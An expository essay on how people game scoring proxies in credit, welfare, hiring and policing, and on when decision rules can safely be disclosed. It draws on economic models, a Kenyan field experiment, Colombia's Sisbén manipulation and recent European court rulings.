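A lender who checks a payslip against tax records catches a forged image and gets a more reliable income figure. Cofone and Strandburg favour such changes because they think strengthening a proxy's connection to the ideal criterion makes it more accurate and harder to game. A decision-maker who can't get better data can still rely less on the features that people change most easily.

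### Longer records and better-checked data

If a lender looks at an applicant's average bank balance over the past year, the woman who borrowed her brother's money for a week would have to keep it for the whole year to look equally good. The yearly average also measures honest applicants more accurately, because it no longer matters whether the lender checks just before or just after payday. But it disadvantages people without a year of records, such as recent immigrants and anyone who has just opened a first account.

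Checking the data can help too, depending on who does it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes how people respond when governments use possessions as a proxy for poverty, as they often do in poorer countries. After a census in Indonesia added a question about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported ownership by 16% in a later survey. An inspector who visited the home would be harder to mislead. But in Colombia, after local officials learned the eligibility rule for a social programme, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget. An official record is therefore a safeguard only if the officials who keep it have no reason to help applicants cheat.

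### Giving a gameable feature less weight

In Frankel and Kartik's model, a decision-maker can reduce gaming by lowering β, the weight on the feature, even if the feature stays just as easy to change.

Take the earlier case, in which natural action η and gaming ability γ are independent with variances of 1 and m = 1, and let both have a mean of zero. The displayed feature is x = η + βγ, so the decision is βx = βη + β²γ. The ideal decision would equal η. The error is the difference between the two, (β − 1)η + β²γ, and its average square is

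expected loss = (β − 1)² + β⁴.

The first term comes from giving people too little credit for real differences between them, and the second from giving them credit for gaming.

| Weight on the feature (β) | Loss from too little credit | Loss from rewarding gaming | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** (ignore the feature) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| **0.50** | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| **0.59** (optimum) | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
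| **0.68** (self-consistent) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| **1** (naive) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The naive weight is fitted to data from before anyone gamed the feature. Once people start gaming the feature, this weight does no better than ignoring it and treating everyone as average.

A decision-maker who notices the problem will probably collect new data and recalculate the weight. When people respond to a weight of β, the best weight for the resulting data is 1/(1 + β²). If the first weight is 1, the next four are 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and the weights eventually settle at 0.68. This weight is self-consistent, because it is the best one for the data people produce in response to it.

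Yet a weight of 0.59 gives a lower loss than 0.68. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely affects how well the decision-maker uses the data, because a small step away from the best weight for fixed data adds very little loss. It also reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative. The feature explains 68% of the variance in natural action at a weight of 0.68, and 74% at 0.59.

### Why the decision-maker must commit itself

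A weight of 0.59 is hard to maintain because a weight of 0.74 would fit the resulting data better. Applying the higher weight to people who have already acted would cut the loss from 0.29 to 0.26. But the next applicants would expect the higher weight and game more, which would raise the loss to 0.37. The decision-maker does best by committing in advance to underuse the data, and applicants have to believe that it will keep that commitment.

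Frankel and Kartik think a large search engine could reduce gaming by giving a proxy less weight, since websites adapt to its rule in particular. A college that competes with many others has less influence on how applicants behave. Suppose every college gives test scores a weight of 0.68, and one small college switches to 0.59. Students would buy as much coaching as before, so that college's loss would rise from about 0.32 to 0.33. If all the colleges switched together, each college's loss would fall to 0.29. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a government could bring about a joint switch, and that admissions may become less accurate as competition between colleges increases.

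Commitment helps modestly in this example, but it can help much more when the people who are best at gaming have the lowest natural actions. In an extreme case, the self-consistent rule is barely better than ignoring the feature, while the best committed rule is almost perfect. The advice can also reverse if the decision-maker values gaming ability. With independent traits and m = 1, the decision-maker should give the feature more than the self-consistent weight if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what they want to measure.

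### Several features

Most scores combine several features. Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* extends the model to this case and adds an intermediary, such as a credit bureau, that combines the features into one score for lenders. The most accurate score gives some features less weight than a simple fit to the data would, to discourage gaming, and gives others more weight to keep the score correct on average. The intermediary also eases the commitment problem, because a lender who sees only the score can't go back to the separate features and give the gameable ones more weight.

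The pattern also appears in a simpler case with one committed decision-maker. Suppose it adds a second feature to the example above, equal to η plus random noise with a variance of 1, which nobody can change. Before anyone games, the first feature is a perfect guide, so past data give the second one no weight at all. But if a is the weight on the first feature and b the weight on the second, the expected loss after people respond is

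(1 − a − b)² + a⁴ + b².

The loss is lowest, at about 0.19, when a is 0.5 and b is 0.25, compared with 0.29 for the best rule that uses only the first feature. The weights that best fit data produced under this rule are about 0.67 and 0.17, so the decision-maker has to give the gameable feature less weight than the best fit would, and the other feature more. The second feature added nothing to past accuracy, so a designer who dropped all such features would have lost the one that helps most against gaming.

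Frankel and Kartik give the example of a credit score that puts relatively more weight on the length of someone's credit history and less on how much of their credit limit they use, if the history is harder to manipulate.

### Measuring how easily people change their behaviour

To choose these weights, a designer needs to know how easily people can change each feature. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured this in a field experiment in Kenya. They modelled the experiment on digital credit, in which lenders offer small loans by phone and judge applicants by how they use their phones. An estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time. Gaming was already a concern. One fraudster reportedly used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day.

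The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded their calls, texts and other phone use. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants each week instead. The experiment had three kinds of week:

- In **control weeks**, pay didn't depend on phone use, so the app recorded people's natural behaviour.
- In **simple weeks**, participants earned or lost a randomly chosen amount for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call.
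- In **complex weeks**, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income.

The simple weeks showed how hard each behaviour was to change. In the model, changing a behaviour by b actions costs a typical person ½cb², so someone who earns β for each action adds β/c actions. With money in cents, the estimate of c was 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made. A payment of one cent per action would produce about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls. Incoming calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, presumably because someone else has to make them. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

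For the complex weeks, Björkegren and colleagues built an ordinary rule and a robust rule for each characteristic, each using at most three features. They fitted the ordinary rule to behaviour in the control weeks using LASSO, a standard method that keeps only the most predictive features. They fitted the robust rule to the behaviour they expected once people responded to it. For example, the ordinary rule for income deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent, because people with high incomes sent fewer texts. The robust rule deducted only 0.11 cents for each text sent, plus 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening, a behaviour that was harder to change. It kept most of the reward for making calls (0.54 cents per call, down from 0.63).

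The researchers randomly assigned participants to a rule and to one of two levels of disclosure. Some learned only which characteristic the app was trying to guess. Others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed how much different behaviour would earn. Sending fewer texts couldn't make anyone richer, so no response to the income rule could be a genuine improvement.

The table shows the typical gap between what participants received and what they should have received, across all the characteristics. (The measure is the root mean squared error, which counts large gaps more heavily.)

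| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Control weeks, calculated afterwards** | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| **Participants knew only the characteristic** | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| **Participants saw the formula** | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the formula increased the ordinary rule's error by 23%. Replacing a secret ordinary rule with a published robust one would increase error by only 9.3%. Among participants who saw the formula, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the ordinary rule's (p = 0.021). The robust rule also did slightly better when the formula was secret, but that difference could easily be chance. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage under disclosure was smaller and not significant, with fewer than 100 weekly observations for each rule.

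Robustness cost little accuracy. If nobody had responded to the rules, the robust rule's error would have been about 2% higher.

### How far the Kenyan result reaches

The experiment tested weak proxies. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence test scores, so paying everyone the same amount would have been only slightly less accurate for those two characteristics. The experiment shows that a designer can limit the damage from gaming, but a proxy that explained 80% of the variation could lose much more accuracy.

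The choice of characteristics also favoured the robust rules. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight chose them partly because the two rules differed enough to compare, according to an online appendix they added to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* in 2026. These characteristics may be more sensitive to gaming than most, in which case the benefit of robust rules would usually be smaller. However, some of the robust rules were based on preliminary cost estimates and contained a small calculation error, so correct ones might have done slightly better.

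The cost estimates were better for designing robust rules than for forecasting how badly ordinary rules would fail. They predicted an error of $4.02 for the robust rules after disclosure, close to the actual $4.13, but $7.78 for the ordinary rules, far above the actual $4.64.

Running months of experiments before every new rule would be expensive, so the researchers also surveyed 171 people, some of them experts, about how much Kenyans would change their phone use for money. Their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experimental measurements. In a simulation of the income rule, using the guesses still produced about four fifths of the improvement that using the measurements did. The guesses made no difference to the intelligence rule, where there was little to gain.

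Many firms instead keep their rule secret and refit it whenever it starts to fail. In a simulation with three features, Björkegren and colleagues found that this process never settled. Each new rule had a squared error below 2 on the data used to fit it, but the error rose above 1,000 as soon as people responded. The rules swung between relying heavily on the feature that was easiest to game and largely abandoning it. A rule that anticipated gaming had an error of about 7.

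### The burden on honest people

An accurate rule can still make qualified people put a lot of effort or money into proving themselves, as in Spence's model. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Smitha Milli, John Miller and colleagues (2019) define "social burden" as the average effort or money qualified people need to get a favourable decision. They prove that if a decision-maker benefits from raising its threshold to counter gaming, the social burden also increases. They also show that this burden can fall hardest on disadvantaged groups.

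Suppose a college wants students who would score at least 60 on a test without coaching. A place is worth £1,000 to every applicant. Coaching costs £50 a point for applicants who live near good tutors and £100 a point for everyone else, so it is worth paying for up to 20 points in the first group and up to 10 in the second.

| Pass mark | Uncoached score needed, near tutors | Uncoached score needed, elsewhere | Mistakes |
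|---|---|---|---|
| **70** | 50 | 60 | Admits unqualified applicants near tutors |
| **75** | 55 | 65 | Makes both kinds of mistake |
| **80** | 60 | 70 | Refuses qualified applicants elsewhere |

No single pass mark is right for both groups. Even the applicants whom the college judges correctly pay different amounts for coaching. To reach a pass mark of 80, someone who would score 72 without coaching pays £400 if she lives near a tutor and £800 if she doesn't.

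Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan (2019) prove a general version of this in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*. When one group finds it harder to change its features, the decision-maker's best rule wrongly accepts some members of the advantaged group and wrongly refuses some of the other. Hu and colleagues also find cases where subsidizing the disadvantaged group leaves both groups worse off, because the decision-maker changes its rule in response and keeps the benefit.

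*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) argues that designers choose rules with an especially heavy social burden when they assume that people respond perfectly. If people respond with some error, as they usually do, the best rule for the decision-maker demands less of them. This weakens the case for very high thresholds, but it doesn't remove the difference between groups.

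Giving a feature less weight has the opposite effect from raising a threshold. In Frankel and Kartik's model, each person spends mβ²γ/2 on gaming, so lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces everyone's spending by about a quarter while making decisions more accurate. However, honest people with outstanding records get less favorable decisions. Someone whose natural action is two points above average, and whose gaming ability is average, gets a decision 1.18 points above average at the lower weight, compared with 1.36 at the higher one.

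A decision-maker can also set a proxy's weights to reduce the effort people waste on gaming it. An earlier version of the Kenyan study, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), points out that a profit-maximising firm may accept everyone wasting effort on gaming a test if its decisions stay accurate. A government deciding who gets benefits has reason to count that effort as a loss when it sets the weights.

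### Must the NGO ask for five years?

Faking commitment under the NGO's five-year rule would cost a typical uncommitted applicant $52,000, to get a job worth $20,000 more than the alternative. But how much an hour costs someone depends on their circumstances as well as their commitment.

A single mother who is devoted to community service might have to pay a childminder $15 for every hour she volunteers. Five years of volunteering would cost her $39,000, so she wouldn't apply. An uncommitted man whose parents support him would give up only $5 worth of leisure an hour, so he could meet the rule for $13,000 and come out ahead. The job would be worth at most 1,333 hours of volunteering to her and 4,000 to him, so any requirement high enough to deter him would also deter her.

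Requiring a shorter record would still be an improvement. Two years of volunteering is 1,040 hours, just above the number at which faking stops being profitable for a typical uncommitted applicant. It would cost the mother $15,600, so she would now apply. The man with rich parents would pass with either requirement.

The NGO could also accept other evidence of commitment, such as years of low-paid work in a care home. That would help people who can't afford to work for nothing. But an uncommitted applicant would choose whichever route was easiest to fake, so every route needs to be about as demanding for such a person as volunteering. Another option is to pay for volunteers' childcare. This would make volunteering much easier for the mother but not for the man, provided that the NGO didn't then ask everyone for more hours.

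## Does the rule have to be kept secret?

An NGO that requires two years of checked volunteering loses little by stating the requirement in its job advertisement. Cofone and Strandburg generalise from cases like this and want courts and regulators to presume that a decision-maker can safely disclose a high-quality proxy. The decision-maker could rebut the presumption by explaining why the link between proxy and criterion is unusually fragile, as it was for the gang's hideout.

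It would then have to explain why it can't design an equally accurate proxy that is safe to publish. If that explanation is also good, it may keep the details from the public, though it might still have to show them to an oversight body. Cofone and Strandburg compare this oversight to a magistrate's review of a police request for a warrant.

The decision-maker should have to justify secrecy, since it knows its rule best. But the presumption in favor of disclosure starts from a low error rate, which the decision-maker will usually have measured while the rule was secret. A firm whose software found that subscribers to the charity newsletter make good employees may not know why. It couldn't explain why the link is fragile, so it would have to publish a rule that would stop working within a week. It would be safer to ask the firm how hard it would be for an unqualified person to change each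 feature. A firm that doesn't know could first disclose the rule to a small group of applicants and see what they do.

### What errors suggest about the decision-maker

The case for disclosure also rests on distrust of decision-makers, who may have different interests from the people they act for. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. An agency that awards benefits, for example, acts for the public but may want to save money, avoid complaints or hide careless work. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of an elected judge who worries more about the bad publicity from releasing a defendant than about the harm of detaining one needlessly. An agency that wants to hide a shoddy rule won't say so, but it can cite gaming as a more respectable reason for secrecy.

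Cofone and Strandburg would therefore make decision-makers publish their error profiles before anyone argues about what else to disclose. If a lender reports that it wrongly refuses 20% of creditworthy people, regulators learn how accurate the lender is without applicants learning anything about how to get a loan.

If errors are rare for every group, there is little reason to suspect the designer. If they are common, the decision-maker should have to show that a better proxy would cost more than it is worth. If the errors mostly go in one direction, we should check whether the public would prefer errors of that kind. Most people would rather let some guilty defendants go than convict an innocent one, and would rather give food aid to a few families who don't need it than refuse a family that does. So a food-aid agency whose errors are mostly wrongful refusals may be protecting its budget.

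An average error rate can hide differences between groups. If a proxy is wrong for 3% of one group and 35% of another, and the second group makes up 22% of the pool, the overall error rate is only 10%. Members of a small or poor group may also lack the influence to get the proxy fixed.

These are reasons to ask questions, and an honest designer may have good answers. The figures can also be hard to get. A lender sees which borrowers default, but it can't learn which rejected applicants would have repaid unless it lends to some of them as an experiment. Cofone and Strandburg reply that a decision-maker who can't estimate its errors on important decisions has already failed a minimum standard. That seems fair for a bank or a benefits office, but too strict for police looking for ten attackers in a million people.

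### Which parts of a rule can be published?

Disclosure can be partial, and some parts of a rule are more useful than others to someone who wants to game it. The table follows Cofone and Strandburg's reasoning about the parole algorithm, with some qualifications from the evidence on policing and hiring.

| Part of the rule | What a decision subject could do with it | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome variable** (such as rearrest) | Almost nothing, since the designer chose it | Very low |
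| **Data sources** | Little, unless they can stay out of the records or corrupt them | Low for parole or credit, higher for policing |
| **List of features** | Change any that are cheap to change, if it is obvious which direction helps | Depends on the features |
| **Weights and threshold** | Work out the cheapest way to pass | Highest |

The outcome variable is one of the safest and most useful parts of the rule to publish. Once prisoners and their lawyers know that a parole board predicts rearrest, they can object that rearrest is a poor measure of violence.

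A common compromise is to disclose the features but not their weights. Canadian banks disclose how they assess the risk of a mortgage, and Cofone and Strandburg report no sign of gaming, because income, employment and savings are hard to change. They also argue that people can't easily game even features that are easy to change if they don't know how the algorithm combines them. But an applicant who sees "subscribes to a charity newsletter" on the list can guess that subscribing helps without knowing the weight. In the Kenyan experiment, though, the ordinary rule performed much worse when participants saw the whole formula than when they knew only what the app was meant to predict.

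### Who pays for gaming?

Bambauer and Zarsky take the harms of gaming more seriously. In the worst case, they argue, a score reflects little except people's willingness to game it. They worry about a psychopathy test that many parole boards use, because the prisoners it is meant to identify have a strong reason to lie and few scruples about it.

Gaming also moves benefits from some people to others. Credit card companies may adjust interest rates in response to recent purchases, so a customer who knows this can buy alcohol with cash. Customers who don't know this, or who think hiding purchases is dishonest, in effect subsidise those who hide them. Gaming also wastes effort, even when every decision is correct. A sober driver who avoids a checkpoint spends time and petrol on the detour.

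Bambauer and Zarsky also see some good in gaming, because it gives people a measure of control over how others judge them. They don't rank these values, but they object that lawmakers rarely notice they are choosing between them. European data protection law, for example, gives people rights to an explanation and to correct their records, and lawmakers seldom consider how those rights make gaming easier. The equivalent American rules on credit reports are narrower, partly to keep the reports accurate.

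Secrecy is one of several countermeasures in their account, and the alternatives also harm some people. A lender could stop using features that people can change and use their postcode or occupation instead, but it might then make more mistakes about people from poor neighbourhoods. Secrecy gives the least protection against the offenders whom police most want to catch. A large drug ring can send couriers down different roads and learn from who gets stopped, but a lone smuggler can't.

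The law professors Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale doubt that gaming is a serious danger in credit scoring. According to Cofone and Strandburg, the two professors argue that a website owner can easily create links to his own site to raise its search ranking, but a borrower would find it much harder to fake the behaviour that lenders look at.

### When to announce what will be checked

The most forceful arguments for secrecy come from law enforcement. Cofone and Strandburg quote the law professor William Stuntz, who wrote in 2006 that most criminals aren't bright enough to exploit what they learn about police methods. He thought terrorists were different because the most dangerous are clever and highly motivated: "Whatever information they have, they will use." The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argues similarly that if tax authorities announce which kinds of taxpayer they audit, everyone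 else can cheat more safely.

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear worked out when an authority should announce what it will check. Suppose a road is 100 miles long, speeding along any one mile is worth £20 to a driver, and the fine is £100. Each police officer can watch one mile and catches everyone who speeds there.

| Officers | Expected fine per mile if locations are secret | Miles without speeding if secret | Miles without speeding if announced |
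|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | £10 | 0 | 10 |
| **30** | £30 | 100 | 30 |

With ten officers, a driver who doesn't know where they are faces an average fine of £10 a mile and gains £20 a mile by speeding, so he speeds everywhere. Announcing the locations makes ten miles safe. With 30 officers, the average fine exceeds the gain, so secrecy makes the whole road safe, while an announcement would let him speed on 70 miles without being fined. In general, secrecy works better when the fine times the share of the road that police watch exceeds the gain from speeding.

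Lazear applies the same logic to schools. Pupils who find learning very hard may give up if anything in the syllabus could be on the test, so a teacher should tell them what to study. Pupils who learn easily will cover the whole syllabus if they don't know which parts will come up.

In this model, the authority keeps secret only where it will look. Secrecy deters drivers only if they know the fine and roughly how many officers there are. A tax authority could similarly publish its audit rate and penalties without saying whom it will audit.

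The argument for announcing a rule also depends on how people respond. Drivers who slow down for an announced speed check drive more safely on that stretch, and pupils who study a chapter because it will be tested learn it. But if a lender announces that it checks bank balances on the first of the month, applicants will just borrow money to raise their balances that day. The argument also assumes that drivers who slow down on one mile don't speed more on another. Attackers who learn which airports have extra guards, by contrast, can choose a different airport.

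### Checking a rule without publishing it

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues accept that tax authorities and airport security may have to keep part of their rules secret. They propose cryptographic methods that let outsiders check how an agency uses such a rule.

Before it decides any cases, the agency publishes a commitment, which is a string of characters computed from the rule. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, but the agency can't later pretend it committed to a different rule. With each decision, the agency supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that the committed rule, applied to this person's data, gives this result. The proof doesn't reveal the rule. In a dispute, a court can order the agency to show the rule to a judge, who can check it against the original string.

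A taxpayer could then be sure that officials hadn't invented a special rule to justify auditing her. But an agency can apply a bad rule consistently, so someone would still have to examine the rule's errors. An auditor could do this in private, although Cofone and Strandburg point out that auditors have interests of their own, particularly if the agency pays them.

### When a firm gains by publishing

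Keeping the rule secret can make decisions less accurate. In the hiring model by Wang and colleagues, publishing the algorithm makes an easily copied feature useless as a signal, but it can push talented applicants to invest in a feature that is hard to acquire and useful. Hypothetical figures that satisfy the model's assumptions show when publishing helps.

Suppose 50 high-talent and 50 low-talent people apply to a firm that pays £50,000. A high-talent worker produces output worth £75,000, and a low-talent worker produces nothing. A professional qualification adds £20,000 to anyone's output, and a high-talent applicant can get it for £30,000. The firm also uses a secret feature that 80% of the high-talent applicants and 20% of the low-talent applicants happen to have.

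While the feature is secret, the firm can profitably hire the 50 people who have it. Four fifths of the high-talent applicants are hired without the qualification, so in the equilibrium that suits applicants best, nobody pays for it. Once the firm publishes its rule, everyone copies the feature, and the firm can tell applicants apart only by the qualification. The outcome then depends on how much the qualification costs low-talent applicants.

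| | Secret rule | Published, qualification costs low-talent people £60,000 | Published, qualification costs low-talent people £40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High-talent people hired (of 50)** | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| **Low-talent people hired (of 50)** | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| **Firm's profit** | £500,000 | £2,250,000 | £750,000 |
| **Average gain to a high-talent applicant** | £40,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| **Average gain to a low-talent applicant** | £10,000 | £0 | £10,000 |

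In the middle column, low-talent people won't spend £60,000 to earn £50,000, so the firm identifies every applicant correctly. In the last column they do buy the qualification, so the firm can't tell applicants apart. It still makes more money than before, because all 100 workers are more productive. If the qualification added only £15,000 to output, the profit in that column would fall to £250,000 and the firm would do better to keep its rule secret.

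Wang and colleagues also find that a firm can gain more from publishing when its secret feature predicts well, because keeping such a feature secret lets talented people get by without investing in anything else.

Applicants often lose when the firm gains. In the last column, the firm is £250,000 better off than under secrecy, but the high-talent applicants are £1 million worse off in total. A firm may therefore be willing to publish its rule even though some applicants would lose, or be reluctant to publish when there is no real danger.

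The model omits some reasons for secrecy. In the model, nobody can fake the qualification, and every applicant already knows that qualifications matter. A benefits office also has no useful qualification to encourage, since it doesn't want applicants to make themselves poorer.

### Colombia's poverty score

Colombia is a rare case where we can see what happened when a formula became known. In the 1990s it began using a poverty score called Sisbén to allocate welfare benefits, including subsidised health insurance. Municipalities interviewed households about their homes, possessions, schooling and work, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 to 100. In towns and cities, households needed a score below 47 to qualify for the main benefits.

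Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, looked for manipulation in the distribution of scores. If nobody interferes, about as many households should score just below a threshold as just above it, because nothing about poverty changes abruptly at 47 points. In the early years, the numbers on either side were about equal. After the government gave local officials the formula in the late 1990s, many more households scored just below the threshold than just above it.

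The officials are the main suspects. They had the formula, so they could work out which answers would bring a household under the line. In some municipalities, large numbers of households interviewed in the same month had identical answers, which would be unlikely if each family had lied on its own. The break was also larger where mayoral elections were more closely contested, as one would expect if politicians were exchanging benefits for votes. Even before the formula was released, some politicians had timed the interviews to fall near elections.

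This is evidence that publishing a formula can do harm. The threshold alone hadn't produced the break, and officials could use the formula to work out exactly how much to change a score.

This case is weaker evidence against the claim that accurate proxies are hard to game. A break at 47 points doesn't show how well the score had measured poverty before. Families also didn't have to tear up their floors or give away their refrigerators, because somebody wrote down false answers, which would have defeated an accurate score as easily as an inaccurate one. The officials who kept the records had their own reasons to cheat. Cofone and Strandburg worry about this kind of principal-agent problem, though here disclosure made it worse.

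The government had given the formula to the people best placed to misuse it. Keeping it secret would have made scores harder to manipulate, but so would using inspectors from outside the municipality. A benefit that shrank gradually as the score rose would have reduced the reward for moving a household from 48 points to 46. Researchers could detect the fraud only because they had the scores, so publishing the distribution of scores in each municipality could help expose manipulation without revealing the formula.

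### What European law requires

In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on how much a company must explain about an automated credit assessment (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer in Vienna a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had judged her not creditworthy enough. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result.

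The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. The company might instead tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

If a lender tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with €200 less debt, she knows what to aim for. This kind of explanation is more useful than a formula to both honest and dishonest applicants. The risk of gaming is small if the feature is hard to fake. Each explanation also describes only one applicant's case, but a website that collected thousands of them could probably reconstruct much of the rule.

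The court ruled on trade secrets, not on gaming as such. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Austria couldn't make a general rule that trade secrets take priority. The role of the authority or court resembles that of the oversight body Cofone and Strandburg propose for fragile proxies.

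The right applies only to automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and EU law lets member states restrict it to protect important public interests, including taxation and social security. Cofone and Strandburg note that in the United States, lenders must give applicants some information about why they refused a loan, but agencies may withhold guidelines for law enforcement investigations if disclosure could help people get around the law.

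### Disputes with tax and welfare agencies

Recent disputes have mostly ended in partial disclosure, and agencies have often resisted releasing information that would be of little use to a cheat.

In Britain, the tax adviser Tom Elsbury asked the tax authority, HMRC, whether it used generative AI to check claims for research and development tax relief. HMRC first said that it held relevant information but wouldn't release it. It later refused to confirm or deny that it held any, arguing that an answer could help people evade tax. The Information Commissioner accepted this argument, but in August 2025 a tribunal ordered HMRC to say whether it held the information, because it thought that silence would damage taxpayers' trust. The risk of gaming was slight, since a fraudster who knew that HMRC used AI still wouldn't know which claims the AI picks out.

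The Department for Work and Pensions, which released heavily redacted details of its fraud model, also gave the campaign group Public Law Project an internal analysis of the model in 2024. The model checks requests for advance benefit payments, and the analysis found that its results differed significantly by age, disability, marital status and nationality. This is close to the error profile that Cofone and Strandburg want every agency to publish, and claimants can't use it to work out how to escape an investigation.

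France's family benefits agency, CNAF, gave the campaign group La Quadrature du Net the code of older versions of its risk-scoring algorithm but withheld the version then in use, arguing that fraudsters could exploit it. The old code raised a claimant's risk score for having a low income, being unemployed, or working while receiving a disability allowance. Few people would give up a benefit or find a better job just to avoid an inspection, so these features are hard to game. But publishing them gave critics grounds to argue that the agency was targeting poor and disabled people. In October 2024, a coalition of 15 organisations challenged the algorithm before the Council of State, France's highest administrative court.

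Spain's Supreme Court went furthest, ordering the government in September 2025 to give the foundation Civio the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio had asked for the code after finding that BOSCO wrongly refused some eligible people. The government had objected, citing intellectual property and the security of its systems. BOSCO applies conditions already published in law, such as limits on household income, so someone prepared to lie about their income could have learned what to say from the regulations. People whom the program wrongly refused needed the code to find the mistake.
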